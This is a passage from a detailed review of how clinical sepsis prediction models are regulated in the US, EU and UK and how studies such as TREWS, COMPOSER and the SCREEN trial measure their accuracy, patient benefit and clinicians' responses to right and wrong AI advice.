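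| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will control the risks | Earlier alerts may have prevented some recorded outcomes, so include test hospitals where staff do not see the scores |

The FDA expects the test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from several other sites. A maker therefore can't rely on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

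Suppose the current version catches 60% of septic patients with a positive predictive value of 20%. The retrained version catches 63%, but its positive predictive value is 17%. Among 10,000 patients, of whom 400 have sepsis, it would catch 12 more cases and raise about 270 more false alarms. The new version has failed one of the limits, so the plan doesn't allow its release, even if the maker thinks the trade-off is worthwhile. The maker can retrain it, keep the old version or apply to the FDA. Because the limits were fixed beforehand, the maker can't pick the measure that makes the update look best after seeing the results.

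Badly chosen limits can still let a poor update through. If the current version catches 70% of septic patients, a replacement that catches only 60% would pass the hypothetical test. A better protocol would compare each new version with the one it replaces. It would also set separate limits for intensive care, because Dutta and colleagues found lower accuracy there and a hospital-wide average could hide a further fall.

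### What still needs a new application

A plan covers only the changes it lists, and only if the maker tests them as promised. According to Healthcare Dive, the changes must also stay within the device's intended use. The rules would probably apply to the invented sepsis model as follows.

| Change | New application? |
|---|---|
| Annual retraining that passes every limit | No |
| Annual retraining that fails a limit | Yes, if the maker still wants to release it |
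| Annual retraining with a different test from the one in the plan | Probably |
| Adding clinical notes as an input | Probably, because the plan does not list it |
| Extending the model from adults to children | Yes, because this changes the intended use |
| A minor repair that does not significantly affect safety or effectiveness | No, but the maker must document it |
| Changing the plan's own acceptance limits | Probably, because the FDA authorised the plan with those limits |

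The FDA says that deviating from the plan would generally make a device "adulterated" and "misbranded", terms for products that US law bars from sale. The agency can respond with measures such as seizure or a court order. A maker can choose not to carry out a planned change without deviating from the plan.

The law also limits how companies can use a product changed under another company's plan to support their own applications. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k) application, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older product has a plan, the maker must compare its device with the version the FDA authorised before any planned changes, unless the agency has cleared a changed version in a later application. Without this rule, a rival could base its application on a model whose test results the FDA had never seen.

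Hospitals should be able to find out what has changed. The FDA recommends that makers state in the labelling that a device has a plan and warn that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. When they release updates, makers should describe each change, the data behind it and the device's current performance, for example in a version history, though they may leave out trade secrets. Nurses and doctors would benefit most from knowing the new false-alarm rate and the kinds of patient for whom the model has become less reliable.

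Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes: the 510(k), the De Novo request for new types of device, and premarket approval for the highest-risk devices. Several of the hypothetical cases in the FDA's guidance could arise in intensive care, including software for patient monitoring, for ventilator settings and for checking the position of a feeding tube on an X-ray.

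### Models that change too often for a plan

Freyer and colleagues warn that change control plans may not be enough for highly adaptive models. A plan has to describe specific changes before they happen, but a model that learns continuously may change in ways its maker didn't foresee. The FDA's guidance covers both manual and automatic updates, including continuous learning, but automatic updates still have to follow the protocol and meet its acceptance limits.

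Testing each new version of a sepsis model quickly is hard because a single hospital has few cases. A hospital with 300 sepsis cases a year has about six a week. If the model updated weekly and the hospital tested each version on that week's patients, one extra missed case would lower the measured sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. Fifty such hospitals together would have about 300 cases a week, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 5.5 points. The results would also come late, because hospitals may need days to establish which patients had sepsis. If an adaptive model can change only after passing a test on enough confirmed cases, it is in practice a series of numbered versions.

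Language models pose a different problem, because the maker of a medical tool may not control the model inside it. Abou Mrad and colleagues, writing about AI systems that grade clinical text from other systems, say that a vendor's update to the underlying model creates a new version of the grader, even if the product name stays the same. The same would be true of a sepsis system like the later version of COMPOSER, which uses a language model to search patients' notes. Its maker could promise to test each update before using it, but could hardly describe in advance what another company will change.

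The case for plans is stronger when the changes are small and predictable. Correcting the risk scale of a model that has lost calibration, as Kopanitsa's sepsis model did, suits a plan well because it changes only two numbers in a known formula and the maker can state exactly what the result should achieve. If each correction required a new application, the maker would have a reason to leave the faulty risk estimates in place. Annual retraining with the same inputs is also a reasonable candidate. A rebuild as extensive as version 2 of Epic's model would be much harder to describe beforehand, so a fresh review is worth the delay.

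Plans require the FDA to trust the maker. The agency reviews the test method once, and the maker then runs the tests and decides whether each update passes. If the method contains a mistake, every later version can pass with the same mistake. If a plan had defined sepsis by billing codes, as Epic did for version 1, retrained versions could have met every limit and still missed many septic patients in independent tests. The FDA therefore needs to examine how a plan defines sepsis and when it starts counting scores, as well as its limits.

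Freyer and colleagues describe two other proposals for regulating models that change often. The first would create voluntary alternative pathways, in which developers choose a type of review that suits their system's design and risks. The second, which Freyer's group suggested earlier, is that regulators stop enforcing some requirements for low-risk AI, combined with close monitoring of the market to confirm that the risk is low. A sepsis alarm in intensive care would be a poor candidate for the second approach because a missed case can be fatal.

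### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law has no equivalent of the four US criteria. Freyer and colleagues compare the systems, and the main differences for a sepsis model are these:

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the device | The FDA | Certification bodies, for all but the lowest-risk devices | Certification bodies, under rules and guidance from the medicines regulator, the MHRA |
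| Decision support | Exempt if it meets the four criteria | A device, because it has a medical purpose | A device, because it has a medical purpose |
| Changes agreed in advance | The FDA can authorise a plan with the device | No plan in device law, but the AI Act recognises changes foreseen at certification | The MHRA intends to introduce plans |

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker manages changes through its quality system but submits substantial ones, such as those that affect safety or the intended purpose, to the certification body. Intensive-care decision support usually falls into risk class IIa or higher, which also makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

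Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and the original assessment covered. A maker could use this exemption much like a US change control plan. But the Medical Device Regulation has no matching exemption, so it might still require a new assessment for an update that needs none under the AI Act.

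Local tuning could create more work for European hospitals. Freyer and colleagues note that a hospital that significantly modifies a high-risk system or changes its intended purpose can become its legal "provider" and take on duties that normally belong to the maker. A hospital that adjusts a sepsis model's parameters itself would need to know whether the original certification allowed for the change. The hospital's legal position is probably safer if the maker does the tuning as part of a certified procedure.

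Article 14 of the AI Act also requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override an output. The article specifically mentions automation bias. The FDA considers automation bias when deciding whether software is a device, whereas the EU requires makers to address it in the design of a regulated system. The hospital remains responsible for human oversight in daily use.

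An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Medical Device Regulation still applies in the meantime.

The MHRA has helped write international guiding principles for change control plans. It also runs the AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" in which developers and regulators try out new devices and new ways to regulate them under controlled conditions. When Freyer and colleagues published their comparison in March 2026, the programme was in its second phase and included no system designed specifically for intensive care. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up sandboxes too. Sandboxes could be a good place to test frequent updates, because a regulator could watch a model go through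 several versions before deciding what its change control plan should allow.

### What regulators learn after authorisation

When a maker updates a US device under its plan, it records the change and its analysis in its own quality-system files. The FDA doesn't review the results before the new version reaches patients, so problems that the tests missed can only be found once the device is in use.

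Incident reports are poorly suited to finding diagnostic errors. Staff know at once when a ventilator stops, but when a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, nothing appears on the screen and the patient's decline looks like the disease itself, so the nurse may have no reason to check the model's score. False alarms are visible, but when most alerts are wrong, staff have little reason to report another one.

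A gradual loss of accuracy is hard to notice from single cases. The Michigan researchers had to compare the scores from Epic's model with outcomes across tens of thousands of hospital stays to show how many sepsis cases it missed. A report about one missed patient would have shown only that the model can miss sepsis, as every such model can.

Freyer and colleagues call for comprehensive surveillance after launch to detect falling performance. For a sepsis model, that would mean regularly counting missed cases and false alarms across all patients, with separate figures for intensive care. Hospitals would also need to record which version produced each score and how they had tuned it. Otherwise, a regulator pooling results from two hospitals might not see that only one hospital's tuned model had become unsafe.

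## Whether alerts improve patient outcomes

Most research on sepsis alerts measures their accuracy, not whether they save lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies of alerts in emergency care, only three of which examined patient outcomes or treatment once a hospital was using the alert.

### How a correct alert can fail to help

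Clinicians may already know that a patient is ill before an alert fires. Kamran and colleagues found that most septic patients at Michigan had an order for a relevant test or treatment before they met the formal criteria for sepsis. An alert that comes after such an order gives staff little new information.

Staff may also ignore alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Staff can act on an alert without clicking to acknowledge it, so the true response rate may have been higher. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a model can stay accurate but stop helping patients if staff change how they work and no longer act on its alerts.

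Responding promptly to an alert helps patients only if the treatment works. US hospitals report how often they complete SEP-1, a "bundle" of steps with strict time limits that includes lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and, for some patients, a large dose of intravenous fluid. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) note that some of these steps lack strong evidence of benefit. Recent trials in well-equipped hospitals found similar mortality whether doctors gave more or less fluid after the first treatment, and in one African trial aggressive fluid treatment was associated with more deaths. The evidence for early antibiotics is stronger, though much of it is observational.

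An invented example shows how quickly the possible benefit shrinks.

| Step | Share | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | | 1,000 |
| The model flags them | 80% | 800 |
| The alert comes before clinicians start treatment | 50% | 400 |
| Clinicians act on the alert | 70% | 280 |
| Earlier treatment prevents a death | 3% | about 8 |

Raising the model's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would save about one more life, while raising the share of alerts that clinicians act on from 70% to 90% would save two more without changing the model.

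False alarms can also harm patients. If the positive predictive value is 12%, the 800 correct flags come with nearly 5,900 wrong ones. If 5% of the wrongly flagged patients receive antibiotics, that is about 290 unnecessary courses for eight lives saved. Many hospitals would accept that trade-off, but antibiotics have side effects, and *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* warns that screening may increase infections with drug-resistant bacteria. Researchers can't tell from sensitivity and AUROC whether the benefits outweigh these harms, so they have to track patient outcomes.

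### How clinicians responded to TREWS

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use at two academic and three community hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. Suchi Saria, one of the paper's senior authors, is also affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

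When TREWS flags a patient, a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, can open the alert, see what prompted it and record whether the patient has sepsis.

| | Hospital encounters |
|---|---|
| Screened by TREWS | 469,419 |
| Flagged | 31,591 |
| Flagged, and a clinician recorded a judgement | 28,243 |
| Flagged, and the clinician confirmed sepsis | 10,644 |

Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the patients TREWS flagged, and on 73% within three hours. In earlier studies of decision support, they typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians responded more often to TREWS because it sent relatively few alerts, fitted into the record system staff already used and showed why each patient was flagged.

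The team later applied fixed criteria to the records and identified 9,805 encounters with sepsis. TREWS had flagged 8,033 of them, a sensitivity of 82%. These made up about 25% of all the encounters it flagged, whereas clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Only about half of the 10,644 patients whom clinicians confirmed as septic met the criteria (5,388). Some of the others probably had early or mild sepsis that prompt treatment stopped or that the criteria missed. Others may have had no sepsis, in which case the alert may have led to unnecessary antibiotics. The counts can't show how many patients fit each explanation.

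Clinicians also rejected correct alerts. When they evaluated alerts for patients who met the criteria, they judged that 29% of those patients did not have sepsis at that time. This could be reasonable if the alert came early. To find clearer mistakes, the researchers looked at septic patients who later received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or moved to another hospital. Clinicians evaluated alerts for 2,463 of these patients within three hours and dismissed the alerts for 712. They dismissed alerts more often during evening and night shifts, and when patients lacked typical symptoms, were younger or were severely ill in other ways.

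Clinicians were most likely to believe TREWS alerts for patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise without them, which limits how much the alerts can add. Many intensive care patients have several serious problems at once, so staff there may be more likely to attribute an alert to a problem other than sepsis.

### Deaths among patients whose alerts doctors confirmed

A companion study by Adams and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, examined deaths at the same five hospitals. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms among septic patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts nobody evaluated in that time. Boussina and colleagues report that patients with confirmed alerts also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

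All of these patients were in hospitals that used TREWS. The study compared patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed with those whose alerts were not, so it did not measure the effect of installing the system. Some of the patients with confirmed alerts would have been treated just as quickly without an alert.

The two groups could also have differed before the alert appeared. Suppose confirmation has no effect on survival, and 10% of patients with clear signs of sepsis die, compared with 20% of those with a more complicated illness. Suppose also that doctors promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 50% of the complicated ones.

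| | Clear cases | Complicated cases | All | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 500 patients, 100 deaths | 1,300 patients, 180 deaths | 13.8% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 200 patients, 20 deaths | 500 patients, 100 deaths | 700 patients, 120 deaths | 17.1% |

In this example, mortality is 19% lower in the confirmed group, almost exactly the difference found in the real study, even though the alert prevented no deaths.

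Researchers can correct for such a difference if the records capture it, and Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. But some factors are hard to record. For example, an alert may go unanswered for more than three hours because the ward is short of staff, and a short-staffed ward may also be slower to provide other life-saving care. Bias can also work in the other direction. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to evaluate alerts promptly for patients over 70, who generally have a higher risk of death. This would make prompt responses look less useful than they are.

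The results on antibiotics have a similar weakness. In septic patients, after adjustment, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a doctor promptly confirmed sepsis. But a doctor who confirms sepsis has practically decided to order antibiotics, so much of this difference may reflect whether doctors suspected sepsis, whatever made them suspect it. When the team compared patients by whether anyone had evaluated the alert promptly, whether or not they confirmed sepsis, the difference was 1.12 hours. This comparison is fairer, though staffing could still affect it.

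TREWS may well have saved lives. Clinicians responded to its alerts, and septic patients whose alerts they confirmed got antibiotics sooner. However, the 18.7% figure could be too high or too low, and a hospital that buys the system shouldn't expect its sepsis deaths to fall by that much. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* misleadingly describes the mortality study as a trial, although nobody assigned patients or hospitals to go without the alert.

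### What the FDA cleared in 2026

On 12 May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that its sepsis software was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive FDA clearance. Medical Device Network reported that the company had won clearance with the results of the *Nature Medicine* study, and repeated the study's figures for sensitivity and deaths. The FDA's (2026) published decision summary instead describes an accuracy study with no data on deaths or on how clinicians treated patients.

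The agency cleared the "Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device" on 30 April, nearly 14 months after receiving the application. The software analyses 115 items from the health record and displays a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High". Hospitals may use it for adults in the emergency department, on wards and in intensive care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Clinicians must not rely on the flag alone.

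The accuracy study covered 7,732 encounters at four US hospitals. A computer first set aside the patients who clearly had no sign of infection with organ dysfunction. Physicians then reviewed the other records to decide who had developed sepsis and when, which is a stronger standard than billing codes. They found 233 encounters with sepsis.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Lower limit required |
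|---|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters flagged | 79.4% | 74.2% to 84.6% | above 80% |
| Non-septic encounters not flagged | 89.5% | 88.8% to 90.2% | above 80% |
| Flags that were correct | 11.7% | 10.0% to 13.2% | none stated |

The first two rows are sensitivity and specificity. The plan required the lower end of each confidence interval to exceed 80%. Specificity met this requirement, but sensitivity did not. The FDA cleared the software anyway based on the "totality" of its performance, including the accuracy of individual flags. Only 221 of the 1,895 flags were correct, about one in nine, but the agency took into account that just 3% of the patients had sepsis.

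The test was lenient about timing, counting a flag as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The software's inputs also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, so a flag may partly reflect care that clinicians have already begun. The published summary has no figures restricted to flags that came before treatment, and a similar restriction exposed the weakness of Epic's first model. It also gives no separate results for intensive-care patients, although the study included them.

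Bayesian Health based its 510(k) application on its device's similarity to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA had authorised on 2 April 2024. According to Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis*, these are the only two products in the FDA's category for sepsis software.

The two products do rather different jobs. The ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. It combines up to 22 measurements, including blood levels of substances linked to sepsis, into a single score and places the patient in one of four risk groups. It can't alert staff to a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, but it could help a doctor decide how urgently to treat one already under investigation. Its maker has not validated it in intensive care. The FDA's comparison of the two products contains no evidence that either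 reduces deaths.

FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that the agency did not authorise a predetermined change control plan for the Bayesian Health device, so a major retraining would normally need a new application. The company plans to monitor accuracy after launch and tell users what it finds. The summary does not show that Johns Hopkins used the cleared version between 2018 and 2020, so even a sound estimate of the benefit in those years might not apply to that version.

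### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

UC San Diego's COMPOSER study comes closer to measuring the effect of installing an alert. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients who came to two emergency departments in the 705 days before the alert was installed with 1,152 who came in the 145 days after. They grouped patients by arrival date rather than by how staff responded to the alert, so the study avoids the main problem with TREWS.

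Things other than the alert may have changed between the two periods, so the researchers used the earlier trends and the patients' characteristics to predict what would have happened without it.

| | Before COMPOSER | Predicted without it | Observed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients who died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Septic patients who received the full treatment bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
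| Septic patients who moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The reported 17% relative reduction in deaths is the difference between the 11.4% mortality predicted without COMPOSER and the 9.5% observed with it, or about 22 lives over five months. Compared with the actual rate before COMPOSER, the reduction is about 8%. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the prediction that mortality would have risen. That prediction may be right, since the alert ran from December to April, when respiratory infections are common. But even if the statistical model is correct, the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points for the absolute reduction.

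A rise in sepsis cases also complicates the result. The two departments recorded about 7.2 cases a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 afterwards, an 11% increase. Winter could explain that too, but the alert may have added cases by prompting cultures and antibiotics. If the extra patients were mostly mildly ill, mortality among "septic" patients would have fallen even if the alert saved no one. The published percentages imply about three sepsis deaths every four days in both periods. However, patients in the two periods had similar SOFA scores, lactate levels and chronic illnesses, which is evidence against this explanation. Counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency departments would avoid the problem, because an alert can't change who belongs to that group.

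Mortality fell significantly at one of the two sites, a "safety-net" hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. It did not change significantly at the other, a specialist referral centre. Alerts may help more where staff are stretched, but two hospitals are too few to establish that.

Boussina and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses responded to the alert by saying they would notify a physician. In their example of an 80-year-old man, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours with that response and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "no infection suspected". As with TREWS, the nurse's choice partly reflects how obvious the infection was, so the alert can't explain the whole difference.

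The researchers had no comparison group from the same period, because both departments started using COMPOSER at the same time. They acknowledge that a new alert can temporarily draw attention to sepsis and that five months is too short to show whether the benefit lasts. They also didn't study the patients who received alerts but had no sepsis, so they don't know how many got unnecessary antibiotics.

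Some hospitals have changed the software and the staffing together. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "Telesepsis" programme in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations. Completion of the SEP-1 bundle rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. At Duke, rapid-response nurses review the warnings from the Sepsis Watch model, and its introduction was associated with faster antibiotic treatment. Combining software with staffing may be the better way to use a model, but these results can't show how much the model itself contributed, and a hospital that buys only the software may see much less benefit.

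### Randomised trials

Randomisation removes most of these difficulties because chance determines who gets the alert. Researchers often randomise whole wards rather than individual patients, since a nurse who learns from an alert about one patient may treat the next patient differently.

The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues describe its stepped-wedge design in the trial protocol. The alert ran silently on every ward at first. Every two months, five more wards, in random order, began showing it to staff, until all 45 did. Solomon (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, reports on 60,055 patients, 29,442 of them on wards that were showing the alert. Those patients were less likely to die in hospital within 90 days than patients on wards where the alert was silent. When staff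 could see the alert, they were also more likely to test lactate and order intravenous fluids for patients who triggered it.

The alert in SCREEN used no machine learning, only the quick SOFA score, a bedside rule that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Doctors can work out this score in their heads, yet alerts based on it reduced deaths in a large randomised trial. Far more elaborate models have good AUROCs but no comparable evidence that they benefit patients. The alert may have helped mainly by making staff look again at patients on busy wards, where nurses measure vital signs less often and can miss a gradual decline.

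SCREEN compared a simple rule with no visible alert, so it doesn't show that the rule is better than a machine-learning model. A more accurate model might save more lives or cause fewer false alarms. A hospital that already has a working rule would need a trial comparing the rule with a model before it could expect any benefit from switching.

Each ward ran the alert silently before showing it, and COVID-19 arrived partway through the trial, which lasted from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic could distort the comparison between the two periods. Researchers can adjust for the date because different wards were at different stages in any given month, but it is difficult to adjust completely for a pandemic that affected some wards much more than others.

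The trial also excluded intensive care units and emergency departments, so its result is weak evidence about intensive care. Monitors there already track breathing and blood pressure continuously, and each nurse looks after only a few patients. Staff would learn little new from an alarm based on those same signs.

There is less randomised evidence on machine-learning alerts. The review of emergency care describes a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, in which 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the standard-care group, a difference of roughly one patient in 12. This is encouraging, but faster treatment doesn't establish that alerts reduce deaths. Of the three studies in the review that assessed more than accuracy, two found better patient outcomes, and these appear to be the non-randomised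 studies of COMPOSER and TREWS.

Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomised project at one centre that used Epic's sepsis score. Patients in the group with the score spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital. This measure can improve if fewer patients die or if survivors go home sooner, so the result doesn't establish that the score prevented deaths. Boussina and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown the same result more widely. The result still complicates the poor reputation of Epic's model, because an alert with modest accuracy may help if a hospital organises a good response to it.

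One of the randomised trials took place in intensive care. Shimabukuro and colleagues assigned 142 patients to care with or without a machine-learning model that predicted severe sepsis. Boussina and colleagues report that the group with the model had fewer deaths and shorter hospital stays.

The trial was too small to estimate the benefit reliably. If the patients were evenly divided and about 20% of them would normally die, each group would have around 14 deaths, and mortality would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Few intensive care treatments have an effect that large, so a positive result from a small trial is probably an overestimate.

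A trial would need roughly 5,200 septic patients to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 17%, and more if it randomised whole units instead of individual patients. An intensive care unit that treats 300 septic patients a year would take 17 years to enrol them. The trial would therefore have to run in many hospitals at once, and if each hospital tuned the model locally, they could end up testing different models.

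## When clinicians follow wrong advice and ignore right advice

If a trial finds that a model did not help patients, the model may have been poor, or clinicians may have used it badly by accepting wrong output or rejecting correct output. Accepting wrong output can lead to the wrong treatment, while rejecting correct output leaves the patient where they would have been without the software, which in sepsis may mean untreated.

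Hospital records rarely show how often a model's advice misleads doctors, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore write cases with agreed answers and plant errors in some of the advice. They then compare doctors' answers when the advice contains those errors with their answers when it doesn't.

Drug doses are harder to mark, because doctors often disagree about the right one. Some researchers ask for a dose before and after the advice and calculate how far the doctor moved towards it:

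influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

The influence score measures how far a doctor moves toward the advice, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it in full). A doctor who plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees advice to give 300 and settles on 150 scores 0.25. The score doesn't show whether the change was a mistake, so the researchers still need to know which advice was bad.

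### A biased model for respiratory failure

Acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels, is a common reason for admission to intensive care. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can all cause it, and each needs different treatment. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether a deliberately biased model would mislead clinicians trying to tell these causes apart.

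The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who took the survey between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician read eight cases and judged how likely each of the three conditions was. Two cases had no AI prediction, to measure the clinician's normal accuracy, and six had one. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from the biased one.

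According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased predictions, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

At those rates, a model would lower a hospital's overall accuracy if its predictions were biased for more than about 28% of patients. Below that level, overall accuracy would improve, but a model biased only for patients over 80, for example, would still make their diagnoses less accurate.

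The explanations should have made the bias visible. In patients over 80, for example, they showed that the model relied on low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But to catch the error, a clinician has to notice the highlighted area, recognise that it is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction can't be trusted and then diagnose the patient afresh. The explanation helps only with the first step. It shows which area the model used but not how that area affected the prediction, and a busy clinician may take any highlighted area as a sign that the model detected something.

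The accuracy figures don't show at which step the clinicians went wrong. The clinicians were also answering a survey about written cases, and they work mostly on ordinary wards. At a real bedside they could have ordered another test or waited to see how the patient responded, though they would have had less time to think.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Some experiments with intensive-care doctors use advice from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning program that recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in sepsis. Others use invented advice of the same kind. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes how the program works. It sorts patients' conditions into 750 groups, or "states", with similar measurements. For each state, it recommends whichever of 25 treatment options it estimates would best reduce deaths. It learned these estimates from the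 records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, receiving a positive reward if a patient was alive 90 days after admission and a negative one if the patient had died.

Nobody knows the best dose for each patient, but some doses are plainly dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues worked with experts to define four hazards. One was giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, and another was giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure was already high. They counted how often the doctors in the records had made such decisions and how often the program would have recommended them. They then retrained the program with a penalty for each hazardous decision.

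| | Hazardous decisions out of 984,269 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the records | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained with penalties | 18,929 | 1.92% |

The retrained program made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the doctors, but about one in 52 of its recommendations was still hazardous. Some of the doctors' choices that were counted as hazardous may have been sensible. A doctor might tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well, and the records would not show why. Festor and colleagues describe the original program as a proof of concept that was never meant to be used as it stood. If a hospital used such a program, its doctors would have to catch the remaining hazardous recommendations.

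### How far advice moves a prescription

Advice from the AI Clinician changes what doctors prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the patient data that had influenced it most. The table shows the average difference from the doses prescribed without advice.

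| Information shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Explaining the advice did not increase the AI's influence. Doctors who were enthusiastic about AI did not follow it noticeably more closely than sceptics did, and experience made little difference. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the experiment shows that doctors responded to the advice but not whether it misled them.

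### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, planted errors in a simulation study of 38 intensive-care doctors. The doctors worked one at a time in a simulated unit with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

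The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the study's abstract also counts clinicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. A senior doctor would probably have stopped it, but the experiment didn't test this. About 13 unsafe doses would have gone ahead without a senior's help, or about six if seniors had stopped every unsafe dose referred to them.

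The 29% rate of stopping safe advice matters because most advice from a usable system would be safe. A system might make 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe, which is close to the AI Clinician's rate of hazardous choices. Doctors who behaved as in the simulation would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe doses and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Three unsafe doses would reach patients, and 94% of the doctors' interventions would be against safe advice.

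The results would not be exactly the same in a real unit. A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, and doctors who rarely saw an error might check less carefully. Stopping a safe dose also isn't always a mistake. The doctors prescribed very different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice, so some may have had good reasons to prefer another safe dose.

Junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). Across all the doctors, these requests rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after an unsafe recommendation. A unit that relies on second opinions as a safeguard needs a senior doctor available day and night.

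For one of each doctor's two unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the doctor not to stop it. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe dose go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate how often colleagues have this effect, but most tests of automation bias would miss it because they involve one clinician alone at a screen.

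The doctors probably caught more errors than they would in practice, because the unsafe doses were extreme and nobody hurried them. Doctors do far worse when an error is harder to see. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

### What eye tracking showed about explanations

The doctors in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked properly for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used the recordings to see whether doctors turned to the explanations when the advice looked wrong. The screen displayed four explanations around each recommendation:

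- how much better the system rated its chosen dose than the alternatives
- how it expected the dose to change the patient's risk of death
- the five pieces of patient data that had influenced it most
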